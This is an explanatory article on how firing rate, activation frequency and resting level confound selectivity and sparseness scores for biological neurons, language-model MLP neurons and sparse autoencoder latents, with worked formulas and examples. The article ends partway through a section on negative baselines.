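# Firing-rate confounds in measuring how selective artificial neurons are

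## Selectivity, sparseness and firing rate in brains and in language models

A neuron's selectivity is the degree to which its response separates some inputs from others. For example, a cell in the visual system is selective if it fires at faces but not at houses. Neuroscientists have proposed many formulas for measuring selectivity, and they found that several also change with a neuron's firing rate, meaning how active the neuron is overall. Two neurons can respond to the same things and still get different scores because one fires more. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of AI models, now apply the same or similar formulas to the parts of language models and have the same problem.

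### Firing rate and tuning in the brain

A biological neuron signals with spikes, brief electrical pulses of roughly constant size, so the simplest measure of its activity is the number of spikes. In *Information in the Neuronal Representation of Individual Stimuli*, Rolls, Treves and colleagues (1997) recorded from the temporal cortex of macaques looking at 65 pictures, and counted each neuron's spikes between 100 and 600 milliseconds after a picture appeared. Ten spikes in that half-second make a rate of 20 spikes per second. A neuron's tuning is how much each picture raises or lowers this rate. Rolls and colleagues chose neurons whose strongest response to a face was more than twice their strongest response to a picture of anything else. Even among these neurons, a typical one responded to the faces of several individuals, by different amounts.

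Most neurons also fire a little without a relevant stimulus. This spontaneous activity is the biological version of a resting level, and it varies widely between neurons. In *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex*, Hromádka, DeWeese and Zador (2008) recorded from awake rats and found some neurons with spontaneous rates below 0.01 spikes per second and others that fired at more than 50 in response to sounds. The median spontaneous rate was 2.8 spikes per second, and about 16% of the neurons produced half of all the spikes. When rates vary this much, a selectivity score that changes with firing rate can end up ranking neurons largely by rate.

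### What an artificial unit outputs

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it carries a long list of numbers, the residual stream, through a stack of layers. Most layers contain an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block that reads the list and adds something to it, and the hidden units of that block are what people mean by a language model's neurons. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, define the neuron's output as a single number per token, its activation. In the SwiGLU design, which the model they studied uses, the neuron takes two weighted sums of the residual stream *x* and multiplies them, after passing one through a smooth function called SiLU:

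activation = SiLU(*g* · *x*) × (*u* · *x*)

Here *g* and *u* are the neuron's learned weights. SiLU is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones, so the first factor works as a gate and the second supplies a sign and a size. Their product can be large and positive, large and negative, or near zero.

An MLP neuron multiplies a fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). Positive and negative activations push the stream in opposite directions and can serve different purposes. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) therefore counts each sign of a neuron's activation as a separate unit, called a "pole".

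A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to express a model's activations as a combination of a few active units out of many. These units are called latents. A typical latent outputs exactly zero on most tokens and a positive number on the rest, whereas an MLP neuron's output tends to be close to zero but not exactly zero. Here, *unit* can mean a biological neuron, an MLP neuron or an SAE latent.

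In artificial units "firing rate" splits into three quantities. Activation frequency is the share of inputs, usually tokens, on which the unit is active. Mean activation is its average output over all inputs, silent ones included. The resting level is its output on inputs it does not respond to. Take the six tokens of "The cat sat on the mat" and four invented units, and call a unit active when its output is above zero:

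| Unit | The | cat | sat | on | the | mat | Activation frequency | Mean activation | Resting level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6/6 | 3 | 2 |
| D | −0.1 | 5.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 1/6 | 0.9 | −0.1 |

All four units respond differently to "cat" than to the other five tokens, and respond alike to those five. B has the same activation frequency as A and twice the mean activation. C is A with 2 added to every activation. D looks most like a real MLP neuron. Its activation frequency is 1/6 when "active" means "above zero", as it does here, but would be 6/6 if "active" meant "not zero".

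### One response table, two kinds of sparseness

Most scores start from a table of responses, with one row per input and one column per unit. *Statistics of visual responses in primate inferotemporal cortex to object stimuli* (Lehky, Kiani and colleagues, 2011) used an unusually large table, with the responses of 674 neurons to 806 photographs. The neurons were in the inferotemporal cortex of two monkeys, a region involved in recognising objects. Lifetime sparseness is how unevenly one unit's activity is spread over the inputs, and is calculated from a column. Population sparseness is how unevenly the activity for one input is spread over the units, and is calculated from a row. Selectivity is a property of a single unit, and researchers often use lifetime sparseness to measure it.

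The same formula can measure sparseness down a column or across a row, which has made the two easy to confuse. A common choice is excess kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are and is zero for a normal distribution. Suppose that every unit in a network fires on the same one input in a hundred. Each column is then very sparse, but the row for that input is not sparse at all, because every unit fires.

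Willmore and Tolhurst (2001), in *Characterizing the sparseness of neural codes*, tested whether such cases were unusual. They computed lifetime kurtosis and three measures of population sparseness for several biologically inspired schemes for coding images. The three population measures agreed closely, but lifetime kurtosis was uncorrelated with population sparseness across the codes. Codes built from Gabor-like filters, small striped patches that resemble the preferences of cells in early visual cortex, had rather low population sparseness, although they had been considered sparse because their lifetime kurtosis was high. The highest population sparseness came from principal components, a standard statistical decomposition that nobody had proposed as a model of sparse coding. These codes were computed, not recorded from neurons, so the result shows that lifetime kurtosis and population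 sparseness can diverge, but not how much they do so in a brain.

In Lehky and colleagues' table of recordings, the median excess kurtosis was 1.88 for columns and 9.61 for rows. Hromádka and colleagues recorded from a part of the rat brain where neurons respond to a fairly broad range of frequencies, and found that a sound typically drove fewer than 5% of neurons to high firing rates at any instant. They warned that by "sparse" they meant only the fraction of neurons active at a given moment.

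The distinction also applies to language models, where much of the evidence for sparseness concerns rows. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they were studying in an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs for tracing the circuits behind a model's behaviour. Neither result alone establishes whether a given neuron responds to one kind of thing, which Tigges and colleagues tested in separate experiments.

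Rows and columns do constrain each other in one way. The average activation frequency over all columns equals the average fraction of active units over all rows, because both equal the share of the table's cells in which a unit is active. If an SAE keeps only a small fraction of its latents active on each token, its latents must therefore be rarely active on average. A selectivity score that rises whenever activation frequency falls gives SAE latents an advantage over neurons, regardless of what they respond to.

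### One concept or several

Interpretability researchers usually describe selectivity in terms of concepts. A monosemantic unit responds to one concept, and a polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated ones. The best-known polysemantic neuron, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Observations like this led many researchers to stop using neurons as their unit of analysis and train SAEs instead, hoping that each latent would be closer to representing a single concept.

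Cammarata estimates, from preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main function. Three years earlier, by Cammarata's account, a team at Anthropic scored the neurons of a small one-layer model on a 14-point rubric, and the median neuron got a zero. Cammarata believes better tools and newer models explain the gap. They may, but the two figures also come from different scoring methods. Cammarata concedes that the 90% figure changes with how far down into a neuron's weak activations one looks. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) announced a labelling study to test the figure.

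A trustworthy score would help settle such disputes, and it would also have practical uses. A large model has far too many units for people to read one by one, so they need a way to sort the legible ones from the rest. Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what makes them fire and what they add to the output, then used them to detect harmful text and to help an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models. Anyone choosing units for such work needs to know that a unit for "weapons" does not also fire on text about cookery.

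Whether a neuron is labelled as representing one concept or several can depend on what one takes to be a single concept, as Tigges and colleagues point out. For example, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that adds the token "John" both in prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The texts that activate the neuron cover two unrelated subjects, but its output is the same for both.

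Automatic scores avoid this problem by replacing "concept" with something a program can count. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025), the researchers first measured polysemanticity by how often a neuron was active across different concepts. They considered this too crude because it reduces a neuron's behaviour to an on-off signal or an average, so they added a score that compares the full distributions of activation for each concept. The score in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) needs no list of concepts. It collects the inputs that activate a latent and measures how much each pair of inputs overlaps in the other latents they activate. A latent for bird wings would score well, since its inputs tend to activate latents for beaks and feathers too. Activation frequency affects both approaches through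 the choice of when a unit counts as active.

### When rate is a confound

Firing rate confounds a selectivity score if the score changes with rate even when what the unit responds to stays the same. If we score each of the four invented units by the share of its total output that falls on its best token, units A and B get 100%. Unit C gets 8/18, or 44%, although it separates "cat" from the other tokens by the same margin as A. Unit D gets 5.9/5.4, or 109%, which is meaningless as a share. If we first subtract each unit's resting level, all four get 100%, so the original score depended on the resting level as well as the preference.

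Anaesthesia offers something close to a natural experiment on how firing rate affects sparseness scores. Berkes, White and Fiser (2009), in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex*, recorded 39 units in the visual cortex of three rats while the animals saw a two-minute film of a walk in the woods, first awake and then under four depths of anaesthesia. As the anaesthetic deepened, firing rates fell, while lifetime sparseness and two measures of population sparseness rose. Yet earlier studies had found that neurons in this area keep very similar preferences for orientation, spatial frequency and direction of motion under anaesthesia.

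The case is suggestive but not quite conclusive. The evidence on tuning comes from other experiments, largely on monkeys. Anaesthesia also disrupts how a picture's surroundings influence a neuron's response, so the cells' responses to a natural film may really have changed. Each of the 39 units pooled spikes from several cells.

Lehky and colleagues compared neurons and found that highly selective ones tended to have low mean responses, with a correlation of −0.52. The correlation became weak when they subtracted each neuron's spontaneous activity. They measured selectivity by kurtosis, which does not change when a constant is subtracted from a neuron's responses, so only the measure of activity differed between the two analyses. Much of the correlation therefore came from differences in spontaneous activity. The peak rate may matter even less. *Selective IT neurons are selective along many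 dimensions* reports no significant correlation between the sparseness of neurons in the same brain region and their maximum firing rate (*r* = 0.14). Claims about selectivity and "firing rate" therefore need to specify which rate.

### When the link is real

A selectivity score may correlate with firing rate because selective units really do fire less, so the correlation alone doesn't show that the score is flawed. A unit that is selective for a rare concept must fire rarely. If the concept appears in a share *p* of tokens and the unit is active on a share *a*, then at most *p*/*a* of the unit's firings can belong to the concept, even if the unit catches every appearance. For example, if the concept appears once in 10,000 tokens and the unit fires on one token in 100, at least 99% of its firings occur on tokens without the concept. A correction for firing rate should not make that unit look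 like a clean detector of the concept.

Low activation frequency allows a unit to be selective for a rare concept but does not guarantee it. A unit that fires once in 10,000 tokens may respond to a single rare subject or to a handful of tokens with nothing in common. Frequent firing does not rule out selectivity either, since a unit that fires on every comma and nothing else is monosemantic.

Some of the most selective neurons on record fit this argument. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* reports that units in this region respond on average to only 1–3% of the pictures shown. One neuron in the hippocampus averaged 0.5 spikes per second and fired 45% of its spikes in response to a picture of Stonehenge, with the rest coming during the other 11 pictures or between trials. That 45% is a share-of-output score like the one above, and a higher resting rate would have lowered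 it even if the picture of Stonehenge still raised the neuron's firing by the same amount.

Units that don't respond are even harder to interpret. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (2026) reports 314 units that each responded to exactly one picture, and notes that any of the unresponsive units might also have qualified if its preferred concept had been among the pictures. The coherence score for SAE latents described earlier always gives zero to a latent with no active inputs, the same score it gives to a latent whose inputs have nothing in common.

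Part of the link between selectivity and firing rate is real, so holding rate constant can remove true differences along with false ones. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model that predicts protein structure, tested whether more stable latents were also easier to interpret. It compared the most and least stable latents, matched on activation frequency, and found no difference. However, the matching had placed both groups in a high-frequency band where almost no latent was clearly interpretable, so the comparison had little chance of finding one. A broader sample did show a correlation, though partly because latents for amino acids were stable and interpretable by construction. The researchers then sorted latents into frequency bands and concentrated on the lower ones.

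Rate can enter a selectivity score by seven routes:

1. Sparseness formulas give high scores to units that are silent on most inputs, whatever the remaining inputs have in common.
2. Contrast indices divide the difference between two responses by their sum, and the resting level cancels out of the difference but stays in the sum.
3. A unit that fires only a few times can look selective by luck.
4. Population sparseness rises when some units are more active than others on every input.
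5. Moving the threshold for "active" changes a unit's activation frequency, and with it any score that counts active inputs.
6. Tests of a written description depend on how large a share of the test examples make the unit fire.
7. The choice of texts affects how often each unit fires, and rules for discarding quiet or busy units determine which rates reach the sample.

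## Sparseness scores that mainly report how often a unit fires

A lifetime sparseness formula turns one column of the response table, a unit's responses to *n* inputs, into a single number. The score depends only on the distribution of response sizes, not on which input produced which response, so shuffling the column would leave it unchanged. For a unit that is silent on most inputs, that distribution is determined mostly by how often the unit fires.

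### Five formulas

The activity fraction comes from the theory of memory networks. Treves and Rolls (1991), in *What determines the capacity of autoassociative memories in the brain?*, studied how many patterns a network can store, which depends partly on how sparse the patterns are. Rolls and Tovee (1995), in *Sparseness of the Neuronal Representation of Stimuli*, later applied the activity fraction to single neurons in the temporal cortex of macaques. It is the square of a unit's mean response divided by the mean of its squared responses. It equals 1 when the unit responds equally to every input and approaches 0 as the responses concentrate on a few inputs. Because the activity fraction tracks how often neurons are active, it suits the study of memory capacity but can mislead when read as a measure of tuning.

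Vinje and Gallant inverted the scale, so that higher means more selective, and rescaled it so that a unit responding to only one input always scores 1. Excess kurtosis raises each deviation from the mean to the fourth power, which lets rare large responses dominate. Smith and Travers's entropy index, devised to measure breadth of tuning, measures how evenly the unit's total output is spread across inputs, so low values mean high selectivity. Zipser and colleagues' depth of selectivity compares the unit's total output with what it would be if every input drove the unit to its maximum.

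| Score | Formula | Value for a unit that outputs *A* on a share *p* of inputs and zero otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Activity fraction, *a* | (mean of *r*)² ÷ (mean of *r*²) | *p* |
| Rescaled sparseness | (1 − *a*) ÷ (1 − 1/*n*) | about 1 − *p* |
| Excess kurtosis | mean of (*r* − mean)⁴ ÷ variance² − 3 | 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) − 6, or about 1/*p* when *p* is small |
| Entropy index | −(sum of *q* log *q*) ÷ log *n* | 1 + (log *p* ÷ log *n*) |
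| Depth of selectivity | (*n* − sum of *r* ÷ largest *r*) ÷ (*n* − 1) | about 1 − *p* |

### A unit that is either on or off

The last column follows from the unit's mean response, *pA*, and its mean squared response, *pA*². The activity fraction is the square of the first divided by the second, *p*²*A*² ÷ *pA*², which equals *p*. Rolls and Tovee likewise explain that, for on-off responses, a value of 0.2 means 20% of responses are at a high rate and the rest are at zero.

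For kurtosis, a share *p* of the responses lies (1 − *p*)*A* above the mean and the rest lie *pA* below it. The variance is *p*(1 − *p*)*A*², and the average fourth power of the deviations is *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − 3*p* + 3*p*²)*A*⁴. Dividing this average by the square of the variance and subtracting 3 gives 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) − 6. The height *A* cancels out of every score, so the scores depend only on *p*.

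Suppose that we run 10,000 tokens through a model and score four invented on-off units:

| Unit fires on | Share of tokens | Rescaled sparseness | Excess kurtosis | Entropy index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every comma | 5% | 0.95 | 15 | 0.67 |
| Every mention of a chemical element | 1% | 0.99 | 95 | 0.50 |
| Random tokens | 1% | 0.99 | 95 | 0.50 |
| Random tokens | 0.1% | 0.999 | 995 | 0.25 |

The chemistry unit and the random unit with the same activation frequency tie on every score. The random unit that fires least often scores as the most selective of the four, and the comma unit, which is perfectly monosemantic, scores as the least selective. Depth of selectivity gives the same values as rescaled sparseness here, so it doesn't help.

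A unit that is silent on 1% of tokens and active on the other 99% has the same excess kurtosis, 95, as a unit that is active on only 1%, because the formula scores a rare dip the same as a rare peak. The maximum possible kurtosis is also roughly *n*, the number of inputs, so values from data sets of different sizes are hard to compare. The entropy index changes with the amount of text too. Over a million tokens, a unit that fires on 1% of them scores 0.67 instead of 0.50.

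### Graded responses

Real units fire at varying heights, so the activity fraction is *p* multiplied by a second factor, the squared mean height divided by the mean squared height. This factor is 1 when all the heights are equal. When the heights follow an exponential distribution, it is 1/2, so the activity fraction is *p*/2.

For a rarely active unit, rescaled sparseness is almost the same whether response heights are equal or exponentially distributed. At a firing frequency *p* of 1%, exponential heights raise it only from 0.99 to 0.995. Kurtosis is much more sensitive, rising from about 1/*p* to about 6/*p*, or from 95 to 597. A ranking by kurtosis therefore depends on both how often units fire and how much their response heights vary when they do.

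The balance between the two factors depends on the kind of unit. *The neuronal encoding of information in the brain* (Rolls and Treves, 2011) gives reference values for neurons whose rates vary continuously from zero to a maximum. The activity fraction is 0.75 if all rates are equally common and 0.67 if higher rates become steadily rarer. Both values equal the second factor because *p* is 1.

Lehky and colleagues found that their neurons' non-zero responses were best fitted by a gamma distribution, a skewed family that includes the exponential, with a median shape parameter of 3. A unit with exactly that distribution would have an excess kurtosis of 2.0 and a rescaled sparseness of 0.25. The measured medians were close to these values, at 1.88 and 0.29. The scores for these neurons therefore depend mostly on how unevenly they respond, because few of their responses are zero. An SAE latent,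 however, may fire on one token in a hundred or one in a million. Across a set of latents that varies this much, the same formula mainly measures how often each latent fires, not how unevenly it responds when it does.

The share of effective inputs also affects sparseness scores for biological neurons. Lehky and colleagues took each neuron's existing responses and added 100 repeats drawn from its responses to the quarter of pictures that drove it best. Mean excess kurtosis fell from 3.50 to 2.47. When they drew the repeats from the least effective quarter instead, it rose slightly, to 3.65. The neurons' stimulus preferences were the same throughout, since the added responses were copies of existing ones.

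### Frequency and scale

Multiplying all of a unit's responses by the same positive number changes none of the five scores. The number cancels in the activity fraction, in kurtosis, in the shares used for entropy and in the ratio used for depth. If one neuron fires 100 spikes per second to one picture in ten, another fires 1 spike per second to the same pictures, and both are silent for the rest, they have the same activity fraction. A code can therefore have high lifetime sparseness however many spikes it uses, although people often take "sparse" to mean that it uses few.

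Mean activation is how often a unit fires multiplied by the average height of its active responses. Doubling the frequency lowers sparseness, but doubling the height doesn't change it, so the "firing rate" that confounds a sparseness score is frequency, not mean activation. Adding a constant to every response changes the activity fraction but not kurtosis.

*Latency shortening with enhanced sparseness and responsiveness in V1* compares responses in the primary visual cortex during active looking with responses to flashed images. During active looking, cells responded more strongly but to fewer image patches, and lifetime sparseness rose. A change in mean rate could not have revealed this, because stronger responses raise the mean and rarer ones lower it.

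The distinction also helps interpret the earlier result from anaesthetised rats, in which lifetime sparseness rose as firing rates fell. If the anaesthetic had reduced every response by the same proportion, sparseness would not have changed. Some responses must have shrunk proportionally more than others, for example because weak ones dropped to zero.

In practice, the scale of a neuron's responses still affects its sparseness score at very low rates, because spikes come in whole numbers. Lehky and colleagues showed each picture about ten times and counted spikes for 140 milliseconds each time, so a single spike across all ten showings is 0.7 spikes per second. They could not distinguish any lower rate from zero. Scaling a neuron's responses down far enough would turn many of them into zeros and make the neuron look sparser. Tolhurst, Smyth and Thompson (2009), in *The Sparseness of Neuronal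 Responses in Ferret Primary Visual Cortex*, found that variability in the responses exaggerated sparseness scores in neurons whose median rate was 4.1 spikes per second.

### Do selective neurons really fire less?

In Lehky and colleagues' data, selectivity and mean response had a correlation of −0.52, which appears consistent with the frequency effect. They showed every neuron the same photographs, each for 105 milliseconds in a rapid series, and kept every cell they could record stably, whether or not it seemed selective. The neurons therefore covered a wide range of mean rates and kurtosis values, which makes the data a good test case. They would have missed any cell that had no spontaneous activity and responded to nothing, but they expected few such cells.

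The correlation mostly reflected spontaneous activity. A high spontaneous rate does not lower kurtosis by itself, so the neurons with high spontaneous rates must have had differently shaped response distributions.

One likely reason is that a neuron cannot fire fewer than zero spikes. Two neurons might receive the same input, which varies from picture to picture along a bell curve. If the first rests at a high rate, its firing follows the whole curve and its excess kurtosis is 0. If the second rests at zero, its firing follows only the upper half of the curve, so half of its responses are zeros and its excess kurtosis is 2.4, more than the median in Lehky and colleagues' data. The difference is biological, because cells further along receive a more concentrated signal from the second neuron. Yet the two neurons have the same preferences, since both rank the pictures in the same order wherever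 the second one fires.

Neurons with high resting rates also respond by firing less. Of the 659 neurons with a measured spontaneous rate, 78 produced large decreases (more than 5 spikes per second) more often than large increases. A neuron that rests below 5 spikes per second cannot show such a decrease. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes cells whose responses to preferred and "anti-preferred" features together span their full range of rates. Such a cell can have low sparseness and still distinguish between pictures very well.

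Measurement noise could also have made the quieter neurons look more selective. Its effect here was probably small, since Lehky and colleagues added random spiking to a simulated population and found that its kurtosis changed very little. The remaining explanations are the floor at zero, true differences in tuning, or both. We can't determine from the correlation how much each contributed.

A computer model provides more direct evidence that sparseness can decrease while units become tuned. Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013), in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, trained a network of 250 spiking units on natural images. Each unit adjusted its firing threshold to keep its long-term rate near a target. The units' preferred patterns began as random noise and became oriented stripes that matched those of cells in the macaque visual cortex.

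When the network started with high thresholds and strong inhibition, its units rarely fired, and lifetime sparseness fell as they learned. When it started with lower thresholds and less inhibition, sparseness rose. Both networks ended with similar preferences and similar sparseness. Units in the first network therefore scored higher when they were tuned to noise than after they became tuned to real features of images. The researchers summed the activity of randomly chosen groups of eight units to imitate recordings from ferrets, but the results for single units were qualitatively similar.

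### The same scores in AI models

The activity fraction can mislead when applied to a language model, because MLP neurons can have negative outputs. A neuron that outputs +1 on half of its tokens and −1 on the other half has a mean of zero, so its activity fraction is 0. This counts as perfectly sparse, although the neuron is active on every token. Scoring the positive and negative poles separately avoids this and gives each pole an activity fraction of 0.5.

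Kurtosis can handle negative values, but it still depends on how often a unit fires. *CRANE* (2026) uses kurtosis to look for neurons that a multilingual model needs for a particular language. For each input, the method gives every neuron a relevance score that estimates how much the model's output depends on that neuron. It then calculates the kurtosis of these scores separately for each language and ranks neurons by how concentrated their relevance is under the target language.

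Using relevance instead of raw activation brings the score closer to measuring what a neuron does, but the binary calculation still applies. *CRANE* uses plain kurtosis, without subtracting 3, so a neuron that matters equally on half of all French inputs and not at all on the rest would score 1, while one that matters equally on only 1% of them would score 98. The score therefore favours the neuron that matters on fewer French inputs. *CRANE* uses the ranking to pick candidates for interventions, and these can expose a bad candidate but cannot recover a neuron that the ranking left out.

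Researchers often use the activation frequency of SAE latents, usually called activation density, as a rough guide to interpretability. In the protein-structure study described earlier, the researchers used it to choose which latents to focus on. Frequency can be useful in this way as long as it is reported as frequency. Calculating rescaled sparseness for the same latents would add almost no information, but it would make the result sound like a finding about selectivity.

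The design of an SAE can determine its average sparseness in advance. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of latents active on each input and sets the others to zero. With 10,000 latents and 10 active at a time, the average activation frequency is 0.1%, so the average of 1 − *p* is 0.999, even if the weights are random. With 100 active at a time, the average is 0.99.

Comparisons between SAEs with different numbers of active latents need to account for how often each latent fires, even when they use more elaborate scores. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* reports significantly higher coherence scores throughout training for SAEs with 10 active latents than for those with more. The difference may be real, but the number of active latents sets how often each one fires and how many others it can overlap with. It is also unclear whether a higher score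 means a more monosemantic latent, because the score has a strong negative correlation, often beyond −0.9, with an older measure of monosemanticity based on how similar inputs are in another model's representation. The paper nevertheless treats the two measures as agreeing.

Entropy has worked better because researchers have changed what they calculate it over. *TopK Language Models* (2025) measures how widely a neuron's activations spread over the vocabulary, and adds a "semantic entropy" for groups of related tokens. To compute the second score, it averages the neuron's activation for each vocabulary token, keeps the tokens with high averages, and measures how the similarities among those tokens are distributed.

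Averaging a unit's responses by vocabulary token restores some of the information lost when responses are listed without their tokens. A unit that fires at random has roughly the same average for every common token, while a unit that responds to one word has a higher average for that word. But plain entropy over the vocabulary would still rank a neuron for three unrelated words as more selective than one for the names of all animals. Semantic entropy is meant to fix this by accounting for what the words have in common.

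### Kurtosis over the vocabulary

Kurtosis can also be used to measure selectivity without any inputs. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied how the neurons of language models change as the models grow. They compared the direction of the fixed vector each neuron adds to the residual stream with that of the vector the model uses to score each possible next token. This gives one cosine, a measure of alignment between −1 and 1, for every token in the vocabulary. They defined the neuron's selectivity as the excess kurtosis of these cosines.

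They applied the score to "Rosetta Neurons", which have close counterparts in independently trained models. They found these neurons by running about 10 million tokens through two models and keeping pairs of neurons that were each other's best match by correlation. Mean vocabulary kurtosis rose with model size for the Rosetta Neurons but fell for the other neurons, where it stayed near zero.

The calculation of this score doesn't depend on activation frequency. A neuron's output vector is the same whether it fires on one token in ten or one in a million, and rescaling the vector doesn't change a cosine. However, the score describes only what the neuron promotes or suppresses, so a neuron with a very selective output vector could fire on random tokens and still get the same score.

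There are good reasons to expect some connection between vocabulary kurtosis and monosemanticity. The cosines of a random direction roughly follow a bell curve, so their excess kurtosis is close to zero. Summing independent directions also brings the distribution closer to a bell curve, and a sum of four equally strong directions has a quarter of the excess kurtosis of each. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) tested the idea on Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B and found that vocabulary kurtosis clearly separated vectors for known concepts from comparison vectors. The paper proposes splitting low-kurtosis neurons into several high-kurtosis directions.

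However, the score now depends on the breadth of a concept, as it previously depended on firing frequency. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a neuron that aligns equally with five tokens and not at all with the rest has an excess kurtosis of almost 10,000 by the binary formula. For a neuron that aligns with 500 tokens, it is 95. A neuron for a broad but coherent subject, such as food, can therefore score far below one for a single rare name. A neuron that aligns with five unrelated tokens also scores the same as one that aligns with five spellings of the same word. A neuron that passes information to later layers without favouring any token may score near zero however selective it is.

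Activation frequency could still affect the comparison between the groups. Dravid and colleagues chose the Rosetta Neurons by how their activations correlate, so the two groups may differ in how often they fire. Frequency may also shape the output vectors during training. In the researchers' theoretical model, the most important features get the most selective neurons, and a feature's importance depends partly on how often it occurs. Common features would therefore have more selective neurons, which would be a real link between frequency and selectivity, in the opposite direction to the bias in the input-side scores.

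Dravid and colleagues also tested which inputs activate one Rosetta Neuron, using its activations to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection of code in several languages. Its F1 score, which combines completeness with accuracy and has a maximum of 1, was 0.98. Another neuron that activates on JavaScript, but is not a Rosetta Neuron, scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 for random choice. This is much stronger evidence of selectivity than a high kurtosis, though it concerns a single neuron. The researchers describe their measures of monosemanticity as proxies, suited to comparing trends between populations.

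Claims about scale also depend on which neurons are measured. *Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) scored 1,000 randomly selected neurons at each model size by their responses to labelled features, and found that monosemanticity fell as models grew. This can be consistent with the rise among Rosetta Neurons. Their number grows roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7, so a fiftyfold increase in neurons cuts their share to between 14% and 31% of what it was. A random sample of 1,000 neurons from a larger model will therefore contain fewer Rosetta Neurons, and the sample's average score can fall even while Rosetta Neurons become more selective.

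## Contrast indices and the resting level

Unlike a sparseness score, a contrast index depends on which input produced which response. It takes a unit's average response to the inputs it prefers, *P*, and its average response to some other inputs, *O*, and divides their difference by their sum:

contrast index = (*P* − *O*) ÷ (*P* + *O*)

A neuron that fires 30 spikes per second for faces and 10 for houses has a contrast index of (30 − 10)/(30 + 10), or 0.5. Dividing by the sum removes the effect of scale, so a neuron that fires 3 and 1 also scores 0.5, but the index still depends on the resting level.

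### The class selectivity index

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted this kind of index from systems neuroscience to image classifiers, networks that assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. They averaged a unit's activation over the test images in each class, then took the highest class average as *P* and the average over all the other classes as *O*. In convolutional networks, they treated each feature map, the output of one filter applied across the image, as a unit and first averaged its activation over all positions. A unit scores 0 if its average activation is the same for every class and 1 if it is active for only one class.

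Because the index uses labels, it can separate units that tie on sparseness. A unit that fires at random on 1% of images has a rescaled sparseness of 0.99, but its average is about the same for every class, so its class selectivity is near 0 given enough images. (With few images, it can score much higher by luck.)

The index undervalues units that respond to several classes. Suppose a unit fires equally for five of ten classes and never for the other five. Its average activity over the nine classes other than the top one is 4/9 of the maximum, so the index is 5/13, or 0.38, even though the unit separates the two halves perfectly. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that a unit with a little information about every class would score low. They therefore repeated their analyses with mutual information, which measures how much information a unit's activation carries about the class, whatever form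 the relationship takes, and got similar results.

### Adding a constant

If a unit outputs *b* for every class but one, and *b* + *d* for that one, its index is *d*/(*d* + 2*b*), which depends on the ratio of the resting level *b* to the extra response *d*. The table shows the effect of adding a constant to every response of a unit that outputs 10 for one class in a hundred and 0 for the rest.

| Constant added | Preferred class | Other classes | Class selectivity index | Rescaled sparseness | Excess kurtosis |
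|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 15 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 95 |
| +1 | 11 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 95 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 95 |
| −1 | 9 | −1 | 1.25 | 0.55 | 95 |
| −6 | 4 | −6 | −5 | 0.03 | 95 |

The unit distinguishes its preferred class by the same margin in every row. Kurtosis doesn't change, but rescaled sparseness changes even more than the class index. Adding 1 to every response raises the mean from 0.1 to 1.1 and the mean square from 1 to 2.2, so the activity fraction rises from 0.01 to 1.21/2.2, or 0.55. Among the other sparseness scores, the same change over 10,000 inputs raises the entropy index from 0.50 to 0.98 but lowers depth of selectivity only from 0.99 to 0.90.

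There is some reason to penalise a high resting level in a brain. A neuron's spike count varies from one presentation to the next, and the variance grows roughly in proportion to the mean, so 15 spikes against 5 are harder to tell apart than 10 against 0. But the index penalises the higher resting level too heavily. If the variance equals the mean, the gap between the two responses is 4.5 standard deviations for 10 against 0 and 3.2 for 15 against 5, a fall of 29%, while the index falls by half.

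An artificial unit has no such noise, since it always gives the same output for the same input. If the next layer has adjustable biases (constants added to its inputs), it can usually cancel a constant offset exactly. Two networks can then compute the same function while their units get very different scores.

### Responses below baseline

A negative resting level causes a different problem, because the sum in the denominator can reach zero or change sign. Neuroscientists ran into this with functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygenation and usually reports a response as a change from baseline. Unlike a spike count, this change can be negative.

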